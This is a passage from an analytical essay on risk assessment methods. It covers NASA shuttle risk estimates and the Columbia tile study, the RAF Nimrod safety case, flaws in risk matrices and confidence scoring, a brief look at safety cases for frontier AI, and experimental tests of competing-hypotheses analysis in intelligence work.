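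The officials also contrasted "numerical probability usage" with "engineering judgment", and seemed to prefer judgment. But the engineers mostly judged the shuttle to be far more dangerous than the managers believed. Ullian's simple count has also held up well. The shuttle fleet fired 270 boosters, one of which destroyed its vehicle. That rate is within the range Feynman thought achievable with special care, though a single failure is weak evidence.

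Engineers disagreed with one another as well as with managers. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the main engines would fail on a mission. Managers gave 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, gave 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center gave 1 in 300, and an independent consultant gave 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman then made his own rough estimate. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which is about 500 engine flights at 500 seconds each. Anyone who disagreed with his estimate could say which step was wrong, which nobody could do with the managers' 1 in 100,000.

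For the same reason, the managers' figure had no process benefit for NASA. Nobody had analysed the shuttle part by part to produce it, so nobody could use it to find the weakest part or revise it when a part malfunctioned. Some small studies before Challenger did use a model, but NASA told the analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data. The experts put the chance of a booster failure at one in 100,000 per flight without analysing how a booster might fail, and the studies estimated one lost shuttle in several thousand flights. A fault tree for the booster would have needed a branch for the O-rings, the rubber seals between its segments, and an estimate of how often they failed. Hot gas had eroded seals on earlier flights, but a single guess for the whole booster left no obvious place to enter that evidence. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later analysis by Kaplan, who showed that the near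 misses before Challenger could have pointed to a much higher risk.

The managers' figure was unsupported, but it became informative when Feynman compared it with other people's estimates and found a thousandfold disagreement. Before seven people died, nobody at NASA seems to have paid much attention to the comparison.

NASA had done calculations about the seals. On one flight, erosion had reached a third of a seal's radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. NASA also had a formula for predicting erosion, fitted partly to data on a similar material, but some measurements were twice what it predicted and others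 half. Feynman's main complaint about the formula was that people believed its answer. So a number from a model can also falsely reassure people, particularly if they ignore the scatter in the data.

The main engines had a similar problem. At first, NASA let an engine fly for only half as long as two sample engines had run without failing. Then inspectors found cracked turbine blades in a fuel pump after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. About two-thirds of the blade sets tested beyond that limit had cracks. Defenders of the limit called it cautious because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that is 1,900, but the other two turbines that had run that long had 17 cracked blades between them. This is much like what safety analysts do when they choose favourable inputs until a system passes, except that NASA changed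 the limit instead of the estimate.

### Calculated estimates and the flight record

After Challenger, a National Research Council panel audited NASA's risk assessments and recommended quantitative methods for setting priorities. Many people at NASA resisted. Some said that a full probabilistic risk assessment cost too much and that the money would be better spent on strengthening the shuttle. Others distrusted probabilities that expressed degrees of belief as too subjective, even though NASA had accepted its experts' judgment that the boosters had a one in 100,000 chance of failure.

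NASA commissioned several PRAs anyway, including one it needed before launching the Galileo spacecraft because Galileo carried plutonium. The table compares the main estimates with the flight record.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle, per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Small studies using NASA experts' opinions, before Challenger | 1 in several thousand |
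| Working engineers, as reported by Feynman | About 1 in 100 |
| Galileo study (ascent only, and including aborted flights) | 1 in 78 |
| First attempt at a full PRA, 1995 | Between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230 |
| NASA's own PRA, 2006 version | 1 in 67 (range 1 in 45 to 1 in 100) |
| NASA's own PRA, 2009 version | 1 in 85 (range 1 in 59 to 1 in 123) |
| Record: two losses in 135 flights | 1 in 68 |

If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. With a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been 39%. The calculated estimates are all within a factor of four of the actual loss rate, but most of them are weak tests. The analysts all knew about Challenger, and those behind the last two versions also knew about Columbia. The 1995 estimate is a fairer test because about sixty flights were still to come. Its range implied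 0.3 to 0.8 losses in those flights, and NASA lost one shuttle.

The 1995 total may have been about right partly by luck. Its analysts assumed that some components added negligible risk, and they left out micrometeoroids hitting anything except the tiles. By 2009, Hamlin and colleagues ranked strikes by micrometeoroids and orbital debris as the largest single danger, at 31% of the total risk. The Reactor Safety Study was almost the reverse, since its ranking of accidents was more convincing than its total. A manager who trusted the 1995 ranking because the total looked plausible would have overlooked much of what NASA later considered the biggest danger.

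In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's model to recalculate the risk at important points in the programme's history, drawing on what engineers had learned over thirty years. She found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, then dropped in steps after events such as Challenger and Columbia, when the main dangers became obvious and NASA dealt with them. It could also rise when NASA gave up safety margin for performance. Over the whole programme, the risk fell almost tenfold. If it ended near the 2009 estimate of 1 in 85, the first flights carried a risk of roughly 1 in 10.

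If that estimate is right, even the engineers who gave Feynman 1 in 100 were far too optimistic. NASA was also somewhat lucky, since a 1 in 10 risk per flight gives only about a 27% chance of losing no more than one shuttle in 25 flights. A retrospective estimate like this is hard to check, but it fits badly with the idea Feynman found in the pre-launch reviews that having flown with a problem before was a reason to fly with it again.

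Shuttle managers did eventually use the PRA. *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process* describes how they first used it to judge upgrades, and later also for launch reviews, decisions during flights and whether to fly a mission to the Hubble Space Telescope. The model could also estimate how much safety measures reduced risk. After Columbia, NASA reduced the amount of foam that came off the fuel tank during launch and added inspections in orbit, repairs and the possibility of rescue. Hamlin and colleagues calculated that these changes cut the launch debris risk per flight from 1 in 250 to 1 in 840.

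### Which tiles mattered

The most useful shuttle analysis may have been one that covered only about a tenth of the risk. After Challenger, NASA asked Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, to study part of the shuttle. *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality* (Ruvinsky, 2003) reports that she chose the heat-shield tiles over the O-rings because she expected NASA to work "to death" on the cause of the last accident and wanted to "try to get the next one". She and a graduate student, Paul Fischbeck, delivered their report in December 1990.

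The tiles protect the orbiter, the part of the shuttle that carries the crew, from the heat of re-entry, and NASA had plenty of warnings about them. It had required that the external fuel tank shed no debris, but after the first flight in 1981 NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. In December 1988 Atlantis returned with heavy damage to the tiles on its lower right side, which NASA's *Orbiter TPS Damage Review Team* investigated. During the Challenger inquiry, the shuttle programme's manager had cited a contractor's worries about the tank's foam as an example of how well NASA managed risk.

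*Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, 1994) divides the orbiter's surface into zones and estimates four probabilities for each. The first is the chance that a tile comes off because of a poor bond or a hit by debris. The others are the chances that neighbouring tiles follow, that heat burns through the skin under a gap of that size, and that the burn-through disables a system the orbiter needs to survive. An invented example with two zones shows why all four matter.

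| Zone | Tile comes off | Neighbours follow | Heat burns through | Vital system fails | Shuttle lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hot, with little underneath | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 200,000 |
| Cooler, in the path of debris and above hydraulic lines | 1 in 250 | 10% | 25% | 80% | 1 in 12,500 |

An engineer with only a temperature chart would inspect the first zone more carefully, although the second is sixteen times as dangerous.

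Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck found that 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failure. An average tile in this critical group therefore carried about 32 times as much risk as an average tile outside it. Some of the most critical tiles weren't in the hottest areas. They recommended that NASA check the bonds of the critical tiles and reinforce the insulation on the fuel tank and boosters that could come loose and hit them. They estimated that this could cut the chance of losing a shuttle to tile failure by about 70%. They attributed about 10% of the shuttle's total risk to the tiles, so the total risk would have fallen by about 7%, probably at a low cost compared with redesigning an engine.

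Someone without numbers might have picked out many of the same tiles by laying a map of debris hits over a map of temperatures and a drawing of the systems under the shuttle's skin, and noting where they overlapped. It would have been harder to rank a zone that was often hit but fairly cool against one that was rarely hit but very hot, or to see that 15% of the tiles was a sensible place to stop. As with the small leaks in the reactor study, the estimates only had to be good enough to put the zones in roughly the right order.

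The report's organisational findings required no calculation. Carnegie Mellon University's *Professor's Study Focused on Space Shuttle Tiles* recounts that the tile adhesive hardened faster when wet, and that one technician had been speeding it up by spitting in it, which weakened the bond. Workers looked for loose tiles by pulling on them with a special machine, which missed some problems. A "wiggle test" worked better, but only experienced technicians learned to do it. Paté-Cornell and Dillon add that the Marshall center in Alabama managed the fuel tank while the Kennedy Space Center in Florida managed the tiles, so the people responsible for the foam did not deal with the damage it caused. Analysts could have learned all of this by talking to technicians, but to estimate how often tiles come off, they had to ask why, which led them to both the glue and the foam on the fuel tank.

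### Foam, tiles and Columbia

NASA acted on part of the report. By 1994 it was using Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck's ranking, along with temperature charts, to set priorities for tile maintenance. In Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003), Paté-Cornell said that managers at Kennedy had specially tested the critical zones and that she had heard Marshall had reinforced the foam on the tank. She was told that the Johnson Space Center in Houston had decided the report was no reason to change tile maintenance. The 1995 PRA reprinted the study in an appendix, so NASA can't have simply lost it.

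The foam also changed after 1990. The Taipei Times (2003) reported that NASA had stopped using Freon in it for environmental reasons, and that loose foam significantly damaged Columbia's tiles during a launch soon afterwards, in 1997. A NASA engineer, Gregory Katnik, suggested at the time that the new foam could not withstand the conditions of launch. If he was right, the chance of a debris hit had changed since Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck estimated it, and their model needed updating.

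In January 2003 a piece of foam came off Columbia's tank during launch and hit its left wing. Hot gas entered the wing on the way home, and the orbiter broke up. Many reporters called Paté-Cornell, who told Ruvinsky that her study "wasn't a prediction" but a risk analysis. The investigation board's findings, published by Spaceflight Now, support her caution. The study had correctly identified foam from the tank as a danger, but it ranked the heat shield's tiles, and the foam fatally damaged the reinforced carbon panels on the wing's leading edge. Inspecting the bonds of the critical tiles would therefore not have saved Columbia. Keeping the foam on the tank would have saved it, but if Marshall did reinforce the foam, the work was not enough.

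The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that NASA's tools for assessing debris damage, including a model called Crater, were inadequate before launch, in orbit and after landing. In a later chapter it criticised safety staff who "frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support". This was still happening seventeen years after Feynman's appendix, despite several PRAs.

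The people at NASA who wanted to strengthen the shuttle instead of paying for probabilistic risk assessments still had to choose what to strengthen. A list of 4,686 critical items was little help, and a manager who believed the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000 had no reason to choose anything. Managers at Kennedy Space Center could use Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck's rough model to decide which tiles to test first, which made it more useful than the list or the 1 in 100,000 guess. But the model could rank only the parts they had put into it, which left out the edge of the wing.

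## The Nimrod aircraft safety case

In September 2006 the Royal Air Force (RAF) lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft and the 14 people on board over Afghanistan. A year earlier, the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished a four-year assessment of the aircraft's hazards. Unlike the shuttle analysts, they had listed the pipe that started the fatal fire, as Hazard H73. If going through a risk process protects people even when the results are poor, this assessment should have protected the crew.

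### What a safety case is

The ministry's assessment was a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with a broad claim, such as "this aircraft is safe enough for patrols", and divides it into smaller claims, usually that the designers have eliminated or controlled each hazard. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as test results, maintenance records or a fault tree. A safety case can therefore include a PRA, but it can also contain very few numbers.

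British regulators used to tell each industry which precautions to take. In the 1970s a government committee objected that such rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, according to NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Safety cases were meant to make operators think about safety themselves. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* traces their spread through dangerous industries, including offshore oil after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The Ministry of Defence made them compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002.

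### How the Nimrod's case was compiled

The Nimrod had been in service since 1969. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of its safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The compilers numbered the hazards and were supposed to give each one a risk category and show how the RAF would control it. They described probabilities in words, and some of these words stood for figures. For example, they called a leak from a fuel coupling "improbable", meaning once in a million flying hours.

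After the accident, the government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out what had gone wrong. He published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "unclassified", with no risk category. H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. The project team later classified the remaining hazards itself and marked H73 "tolerable".

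QinetiQ approved BAE's work without reading any of its reports, and the project team did not read them carefully. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption weakened every layer of checking, just as the shut valves disabled both backup pumps in the reactor example.

It was also a strange reading of the record, because the RAF had already lost at least three Nimrods, one of them after a fire that nobody could put out. In November 2004, while the project team was still working on the safety case, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

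### The loss of XV230

The aircraft that burned, XV230, had just refuelled in the air. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank through a valve, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into a bay, where a pipe carrying very hot air ignited it. In this account every part worked as designed, so an analysis limited to how often each part failed would have missed the accident. Crews had already seen fuel escape from the valve during refuelling and get back into the fuselage, but the compilers did not identify this danger.

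The Military Aviation Authority sets out several other errors:

| What the compilers wrote | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout flights, for extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
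| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was a leak every fortnight |

The compilers could have corrected the first three errors, which had nothing to do with probability, by inspecting an aircraft and talking to its crew. But very few people at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, even knew that the safety case existed.

The fourth error was easier to catch because it included a number. A leak every fortnight is 26 a year. If the leak rate for a whole aircraft were one in a million flying hours, the RAF would have needed about 3,000 Nimrods flying non-stop to produce that many. If the figure was meant for each coupling separately, the gap is smaller, but the Military Aviation Authority still calls the estimate far too optimistic. The figure could have been checked against the maintenance records, which would have been impossible with only the word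 "improbable", but nobody checked it.

### Did the process protect anyone?

Haddon-Cave still supports safety cases. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, he called them "invaluable" when people use them properly. He had concluded in his review that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of XV230. This is plausible because the facts were available and the dangerous pipe was on the list.

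But anyone can defend a process by saying it would have worked if done well, so how often people do it well matters more. The evidence on that is discouraging. Haddon-Cave pointed out that an earlier inquiry, into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, had heard similar complaints about safety cases written by outside consultants and checked by auditors only on paper. After his review, the ministry created an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which has since found that safety cases are "all too often" just stores of evidence with no argument connecting them.

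It is less clear that the safety case made the Nimrod more dangerous. Haddon-Cave said safety cases had become "positively dangerous" by giving people a false sense of security, and the reference to a fire suppression system that did not exist could have discouraged anyone from looking further. But the design flaws dated from between 1969 and 1989, and the belief that the aircraft was safe was based on its flying record. Without a safety case, the RAF would probably have flown the same aircraft on the same missions. The safety case was clearly a failure as the best chance to find the flaws, but it may mostly have reflected false confidence that already existed.

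Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but write them itself, make them much shorter, involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "risk cases". The new name addresses a real problem, because someone asked to show that an aircraft is safe has a reason to stop looking for risks once the argument seems complete. Asking them to list the risks instead gives them a reason to continue.

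### How a risk matrix can reverse a ranking

Analysts often sort hazards with a risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk class to each combination of severity and frequency. The ministry's general guidance, ASEMS Online's *Risk Estimation* (2021), has an example with four levels of severity, six of frequency and classes from A, the worst, to D. In this example, an accident that kills several people is "catastrophic", and it falls in class B if its frequency is "remote" and in class C if it is "improbable", the next level down.

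In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a matrix can put a smaller expected loss above a larger one. This can happen in the ministry's example. Suppose analysts set the boundary between "remote" and "improbable" at one accident in 1,000 years across the whole fleet, and then compare two accidents:

| Accident | How often | Deaths each time | Expected deaths | Class |
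|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire on the ground | Once in 500 years | 2 | One per 250 years | B |
| Fire in flight | Once in 1,400 years | 14 | One per 100 years | C |

The fire in flight has two and a half times the expected deaths but gets the milder class. Under the ministry's scheme, a class B risk is acceptable only when reducing it is impracticable, while a class C risk needs only the project safety committee's endorsement. This reversal happens because "catastrophic" covers both 2 deaths and 14, so only the smaller difference in frequency affects the class. Cox also showed that when the worst accidents tend to be the rarest, as they often are, a matrix can rank risks worse than chance.

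ASEMS Online warns that the classes "are not a measure of risk" but adds that analysts can use them to rank risks. The example shows that this ranking can be wrong. Analysts can also lower a class by dividing a hazard into parts. If they list the ground fire as four separate fires, each expected once in 2,000 years, all four fall into class C although the danger is the same. The guidance asks projects to consider the total risk, but analysts can't calculate it by adding up letter classes.

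Finer levels would reduce these problems, and a matrix is quick to use and easy to explain. A better matrix probably wouldn't have saved XV230, because the project team classified H73 using false information about the aircraft. Exact probabilities based on the same information would also have been wrong.

### Putting a number on confidence in an argument

Someone has to decide whether a safety case is convincing enough to let an aircraft fly. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to calculate how convincing a safety case is. An analyst rates each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings into a level of confidence in the main claim. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such techniques in a 2016 report, also published as a journal article in 2017. They looked for situations in which each technique gave an absurd answer, and found them for nine. Of the other three, two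 had no worked example they could reproduce, and one had an example they could not adapt.

One of the nine rates every claim on three quantities that add up to one: how far the evidence supports the claim, how far the evidence counts against it, and how much is unknown. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an invented system with 21 hazards. They first assumed good evidence that engineers had dealt with every hazard. Then they made the evidence for one hazard almost worthless, cutting the support it gave from 0.8 to 0.05.

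| Version of the argument | Support for "safe" | Against | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence on all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Evidence on one hazard undermined | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Evidence on one hazard undermined, with 19 others rewritten as a single hazard | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |
| Good evidence on all 21, plus a bad operating record | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

Undermining the evidence for one hazard reduced the support by less than 0.04, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable. Averaging the 20 good ratings and the one bad rating would have roughly the same effect. But one uncontrolled hazard can destroy an aircraft, however well the engineers have dealt with the other 20. If the ratings were probabilities, confidence that all 21 hazards were under control could not exceed 0.05, the confidence in the weakest. The support collapsed only when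 Graydon and Holloway combined 19 of the hazards into one, which changed nothing about the system or the evidence. The last row is especially relevant to the Nimrod, which had leaked fuel for years, because it shows that a bad operating record hardly affects the score.

Two of the other counterexamples also resemble the Nimrod case. In one, the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, but the calculated confidence in safety only fell from 90% to 86%. In the other, a checklist asked whether different people had written and checked the hazard log and whether there was information on their competence. Two engineers known to be incompetent could earn a very high score, because they worked separately and there was plenty of information on their competence. QinetiQ's approval of reports it had not read could have scored well on such a checklist.

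Graydon and Holloway accept that absurd results in extreme cases don't prove a technique is bad on average, but they say that showing a technique works would take controlled studies, and they found little evidence. One team had tested its formula on 31 master's students, apparently with the same data it had used to set the formula up. Another had asked 21 safety experts whether its technique would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral, but their opinions are weak evidence of accuracy.

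### Safety cases for frontier AI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have started building safety cases into their safety frameworks, according to Murray and colleagues' methodology for AI risk models. Several research teams have also proposed assigning probabilities to the claims in an AI safety case and combining them into an overall level of confidence.

Averaging can hide a weak claim, but multiplying makes high overall confidence hard to reach. If a safety case depends on 21 independent claims, each 80% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 1%. Raising that chance to 90% would require each claim to be 99.5% likely. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every smaller one, and that simple ways of combining claims often wrongly assume independence. Analysts can avoid that assumption by adding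 the probabilities that each claim is false. If that probability is 0.5% for each of the 21 claims, the chance that at least one is false is no more than 10.5%, even if the claims are related. But someone still has to justify 99.5% confidence in claims about a new AI system, and the sum doesn't account for hazards missing from the list.

Murray and colleagues estimate the amount of harm instead of the strength of an argument. Experts give a range for each step on the way to harm, and a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges to produce a range for the total. The result might be 90% confidence that yearly damage will stay below a certain sum. This partly answers Graydon and Holloway, because the figure has a clear meaning and a regulator can compare it with a risk threshold. Murray and colleagues accept that the difficulty of reaching high confidence partly applies to their method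 too, but believe using ranges overcomes it.

The Nimrod case gives reasons to doubt that. Suppose the compilers had given a range for fuel leaks that extended to ten times their estimate. Even at the top of that range, taken as a rate for a whole aircraft, about 300 Nimrods would have had to fly non-stop to produce the leaks that happened. A range helps only if the experts make it wide enough, and the calibration experiments described earlier suggest people usually don't. The calculation also can't reveal that a safeguard doesn't exist.

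An incomplete list of hazards may be an even bigger problem for AI than it was for the Nimrod. Murray and colleagues suggest that a risk model could support a claim in a safety case that analysts have identified and estimated "all key hazards". But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. What an AI system can do also depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, so a safety case can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. The compilers of the Nimrod safety case similarly misjudged how the aircraft was used when they assumed that crews used the hot pipe only to start the engines.

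Graydon and Holloway suggested three tests for any confidence score. Different people who score the same argument should get similar results, different but equally acceptable arguments about the same system should score about the same, and systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. AI has too little accident history for the third test, but researchers could carry out the first two now by giving several teams the same AI system to assess. A score of 95% from a method that hasn't passed these tests is little more than evidence that the developer's own analysts are confident, as the compilers of the Nimrod safety case were.

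## Analysis of competing hypotheses in intelligence work

Intelligence analysts often have to work out what a foreign government is doing from incomplete and sometimes deliberately misleading reports. They seldom have failure rates to multiply, so agencies have mostly tried to improve their reasoning with structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures meant to make it explicit and less biased. Most of these techniques need no probabilities, so they should provide the benefit of assessing a risk if that benefit comes from the structure and not from the numbers.

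### Why agencies adopted structured techniques

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, wrote much of the early work in this field for colleagues between 1978 and 1986, and the agency republished it as *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* in 1999. Structured techniques were largely optional until two failures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken reports of Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. An official commission, quoted by RAND, concluded that analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions". According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), Congress made structured techniques compulsory in 2004, and Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms.

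Agencies had little evidence that the techniques worked, and adopted most of them because a procedure designed to counter a known bias seemed likely to reduce it. Mandel and Dhami, who had worked with the specialists promoting the techniques, repeatedly encountered the attitude that analysts had nothing to lose by trying them.

One of the simplest techniques is the key assumptions check, in which analysts write down the assumptions behind their conclusion and then question each one. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) describes a CIA paper built around such a check. Its writers identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each, they set out the evidence on both sides, the gaps in that evidence, and what would follow if the assumption was wrong. They also asked whether the assumption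 had once been true but no longer was.

A check like this might have helped the compilers of the Nimrod safety case, who assumed that crews used the hot pipe only while starting the engines. It involves no arithmetic, but somebody has to recognise the assumption as an assumption and then ask a person who knows. Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence on whether any particular technique fixes the problem it was designed for.

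### How ACH works

Heuer's best-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). He thought that analysts tended to look for evidence that fitted the answer they found most likely and then stop, so they missed that the same evidence also fitted other answers. A high temperature, for example, shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Evidence is diagnostic if it helps to distinguish between the hypotheses.

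Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps. In an invented example of their use, a country has moved a large force to its neighbour's border, and analysts want to know why.

Analysts first list the possible explanations, preferably in a group with varied backgrounds. This example has two, an exercise and an attack, though a real list would probably include a bluff. Heuer warns against dropping an explanation just because nothing supports it yet, since a government planning a surprise will hide the evidence. In 1998 American agencies reported no sign that India would soon test nuclear weapons, but it did. Heuer argues that ACH would have made them consider whether India was concealing its preparations. This is plausible, but the argument is easier to make in hindsight.

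Second, the analysts list the evidence, including assumptions and anything that should have happened but hasn't. Third, they draw a matrix and work across each row, asking how well that piece of evidence fits each hypothesis.

| Evidence | Exercise | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| The government announces an exercise | Consistent | Consistent |
| Troops receive live ammunition | Neutral | Consistent |
| The army sets up field hospitals | Neutral | Consistent |
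| Commanders cancel all leave | Neutral | Consistent |
| Reservists stay at home | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| **Inconsistent items** | **0** | **1** |

Fourth, the analysts delete rows that don't separate the hypotheses, such as the announcement, which the government would make either way. Fifth, they count the inconsistent items in each column. The hypothesis with the fewest is probably the most likely, and in this matrix that is the exercise. Sixth, they ask which items the conclusion depends on. Here it depends entirely on the reservists, so the analysts should find out whether the government could have called them up secretly. The last two steps are to report how likely every hypothesis is and to name future events that would change the conclusion.

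Working through the sixth step can be useful even without numbers, because an analyst who thought five pieces of evidence supported her view may find that it depends on only one.

### Where the count departs from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. For two hypotheses and independent pieces of evidence, it says:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of each item

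The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing an item of evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is. Suppose that live ammunition, field hospitals and cancelled leave would each appear 90% of the time before an attack and 45% of the time during an exercise, while reservists would stay at home 20% of the time before an attack and 80% of the time during an exercise. Each of the first three items doubles the odds of an attack, so they multiply the odds by eight, and the fourth divides the odds by four. Together, the four items double the odds of an attack. If the two explanations started out equally likely, the probability of an attack is now 67%, although the ACH count favours an exercise.

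The count goes wrong here because analysts leave out everything marked "consistent", including evidence that fits one hypothesis much better than the other. The matrix also has no good place for the base rate, which is how often such troop movements lead to an attack. If only one in ten does, the same evidence leaves the chance of an attack at 18%, and an exercise really is more likely. The matrix is identical in both cases. Analysts could add the historical record as another row, but they might mark it "inconsistent" with an attack whether one movement in five had led to war or one in a thousand.

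Heuer concentrated on inconsistent evidence because analysts can always find facts that fit a favourite theory, while a single fact may be enough to reject it. Mandel and colleagues reply that this works for universal claims, such as "all swans are white", which one black swan disproves. But most intelligence questions concern particular events, and few reports can rule out an explanation completely.

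Another problem is that analysts who agree about the evidence can reach different conclusions because they use the rating scale differently. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three count more strongly against B. All three analysts rate each item against A at −1, for a total of −5. The first readily uses −2 for strong inconsistency and gives it to all three items against B, so B totals −6 and A looks more likely. The second gives −2 to only two of those items, and the hypotheses tie at −5. The third saves −2 for extreme cases and rates all three at −1, so B totals −3 and looks more likely.

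Heuer knew that the count was crude. He called it a rough ranking and told analysts to make the decision themselves rather than leave it to the matrix. He also suggested replacing the pluses and minuses with the probability of seeing each item if the hypothesis were true, which is the figure Bayes' rule requires. An analyst who did this and multiplied the probabilities would avoid most of these errors, though she could still go wrong by treating related evidence as independent. For example, the ammunition, hospitals and cancelled leave might all follow from one order to look ready for war.

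### Tests on analysts

Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to two groups. One group had just completed ACH training and had to use the method, while the other had not yet had the training and could work in any way. All the analysts read about a detained man who belonged to one of four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the region's people. They learned 12 facts about him, such as his age group and languages, and the percentage of each tribe that matched each fact. They then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities given by Bayes' rule when the facts are treated as independent, which were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

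| Measure | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per probability (0 is perfect) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Match with the correct order of the tribes (1 is perfect) | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Match between ratings of each fact's usefulness and its real usefulness (1 is perfect) | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The ACH group was less accurate, but with 50 people a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that ACH didn't help much than that it did harm. Both groups did badly. Random answers would have had an error of 0.33, and an analyst who ignored all the facts and answered 25% for every tribe would have had an error of about 0.14, lower than either group's average.

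ACH had one large benefit: the analysts who used it were much better at telling which facts were useful. This looks like the kind of process benefit that supporters of structured techniques expect. In the control group, analysts who rated the facts well were also more accurate, but in the ACH group they were hardly more accurate than those who rated them poorly. The ACH analysts seem to have learned something from filling in the matrix and then lost it when they added up the scores. Mandel and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but they call it speculative and want the result replicated.

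Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined what the same 50 analysts had written while they worked. Those trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps. There was mixed evidence on whether the method reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring support for what one already believes. Most of the control group had also put the evidence into a matrix without being told to. The experiment therefore compared Heuer's rules with the analysts' own more than it compared structure with no structure.

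Defenders of ACH can fairly object that real intelligence doesn't come as exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) tried to meet this objection in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, a study of 227 Canadian graduates. Participants read six cases about a graffiti suspect who was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence came in words such as "likely" and in the reliability grades that NATO uses for informants. The cases had no correct answer, so the researchers first asked each person what probability each word or grade implied, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what that person should conclude.

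ACH gave no advantage on any measure. In both groups, people's judgments of which explanation was more likely matched the conclusion implied by their own answers only 65% of the time. When they judged two cases with the same structure, the ACH group's probabilities differed by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 18 in the control group, a gap just short of statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim they considered as likely to be false as true still moved their scores about a third as far as one they considered certain. The participants were not professional analysts, and the experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy, but it does not support the idea that ACH works better on messier evidence.

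Older and smaller studies are no more encouraging. Artner and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment in which structured hypothesis testing clearly improved military analysts' accuracy on one problem but had little effect on another. In a 2004 experiment, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people without an intelligence background. Karvetski and Mandel cite a 2019 study by Whitesmith that found no reduction.

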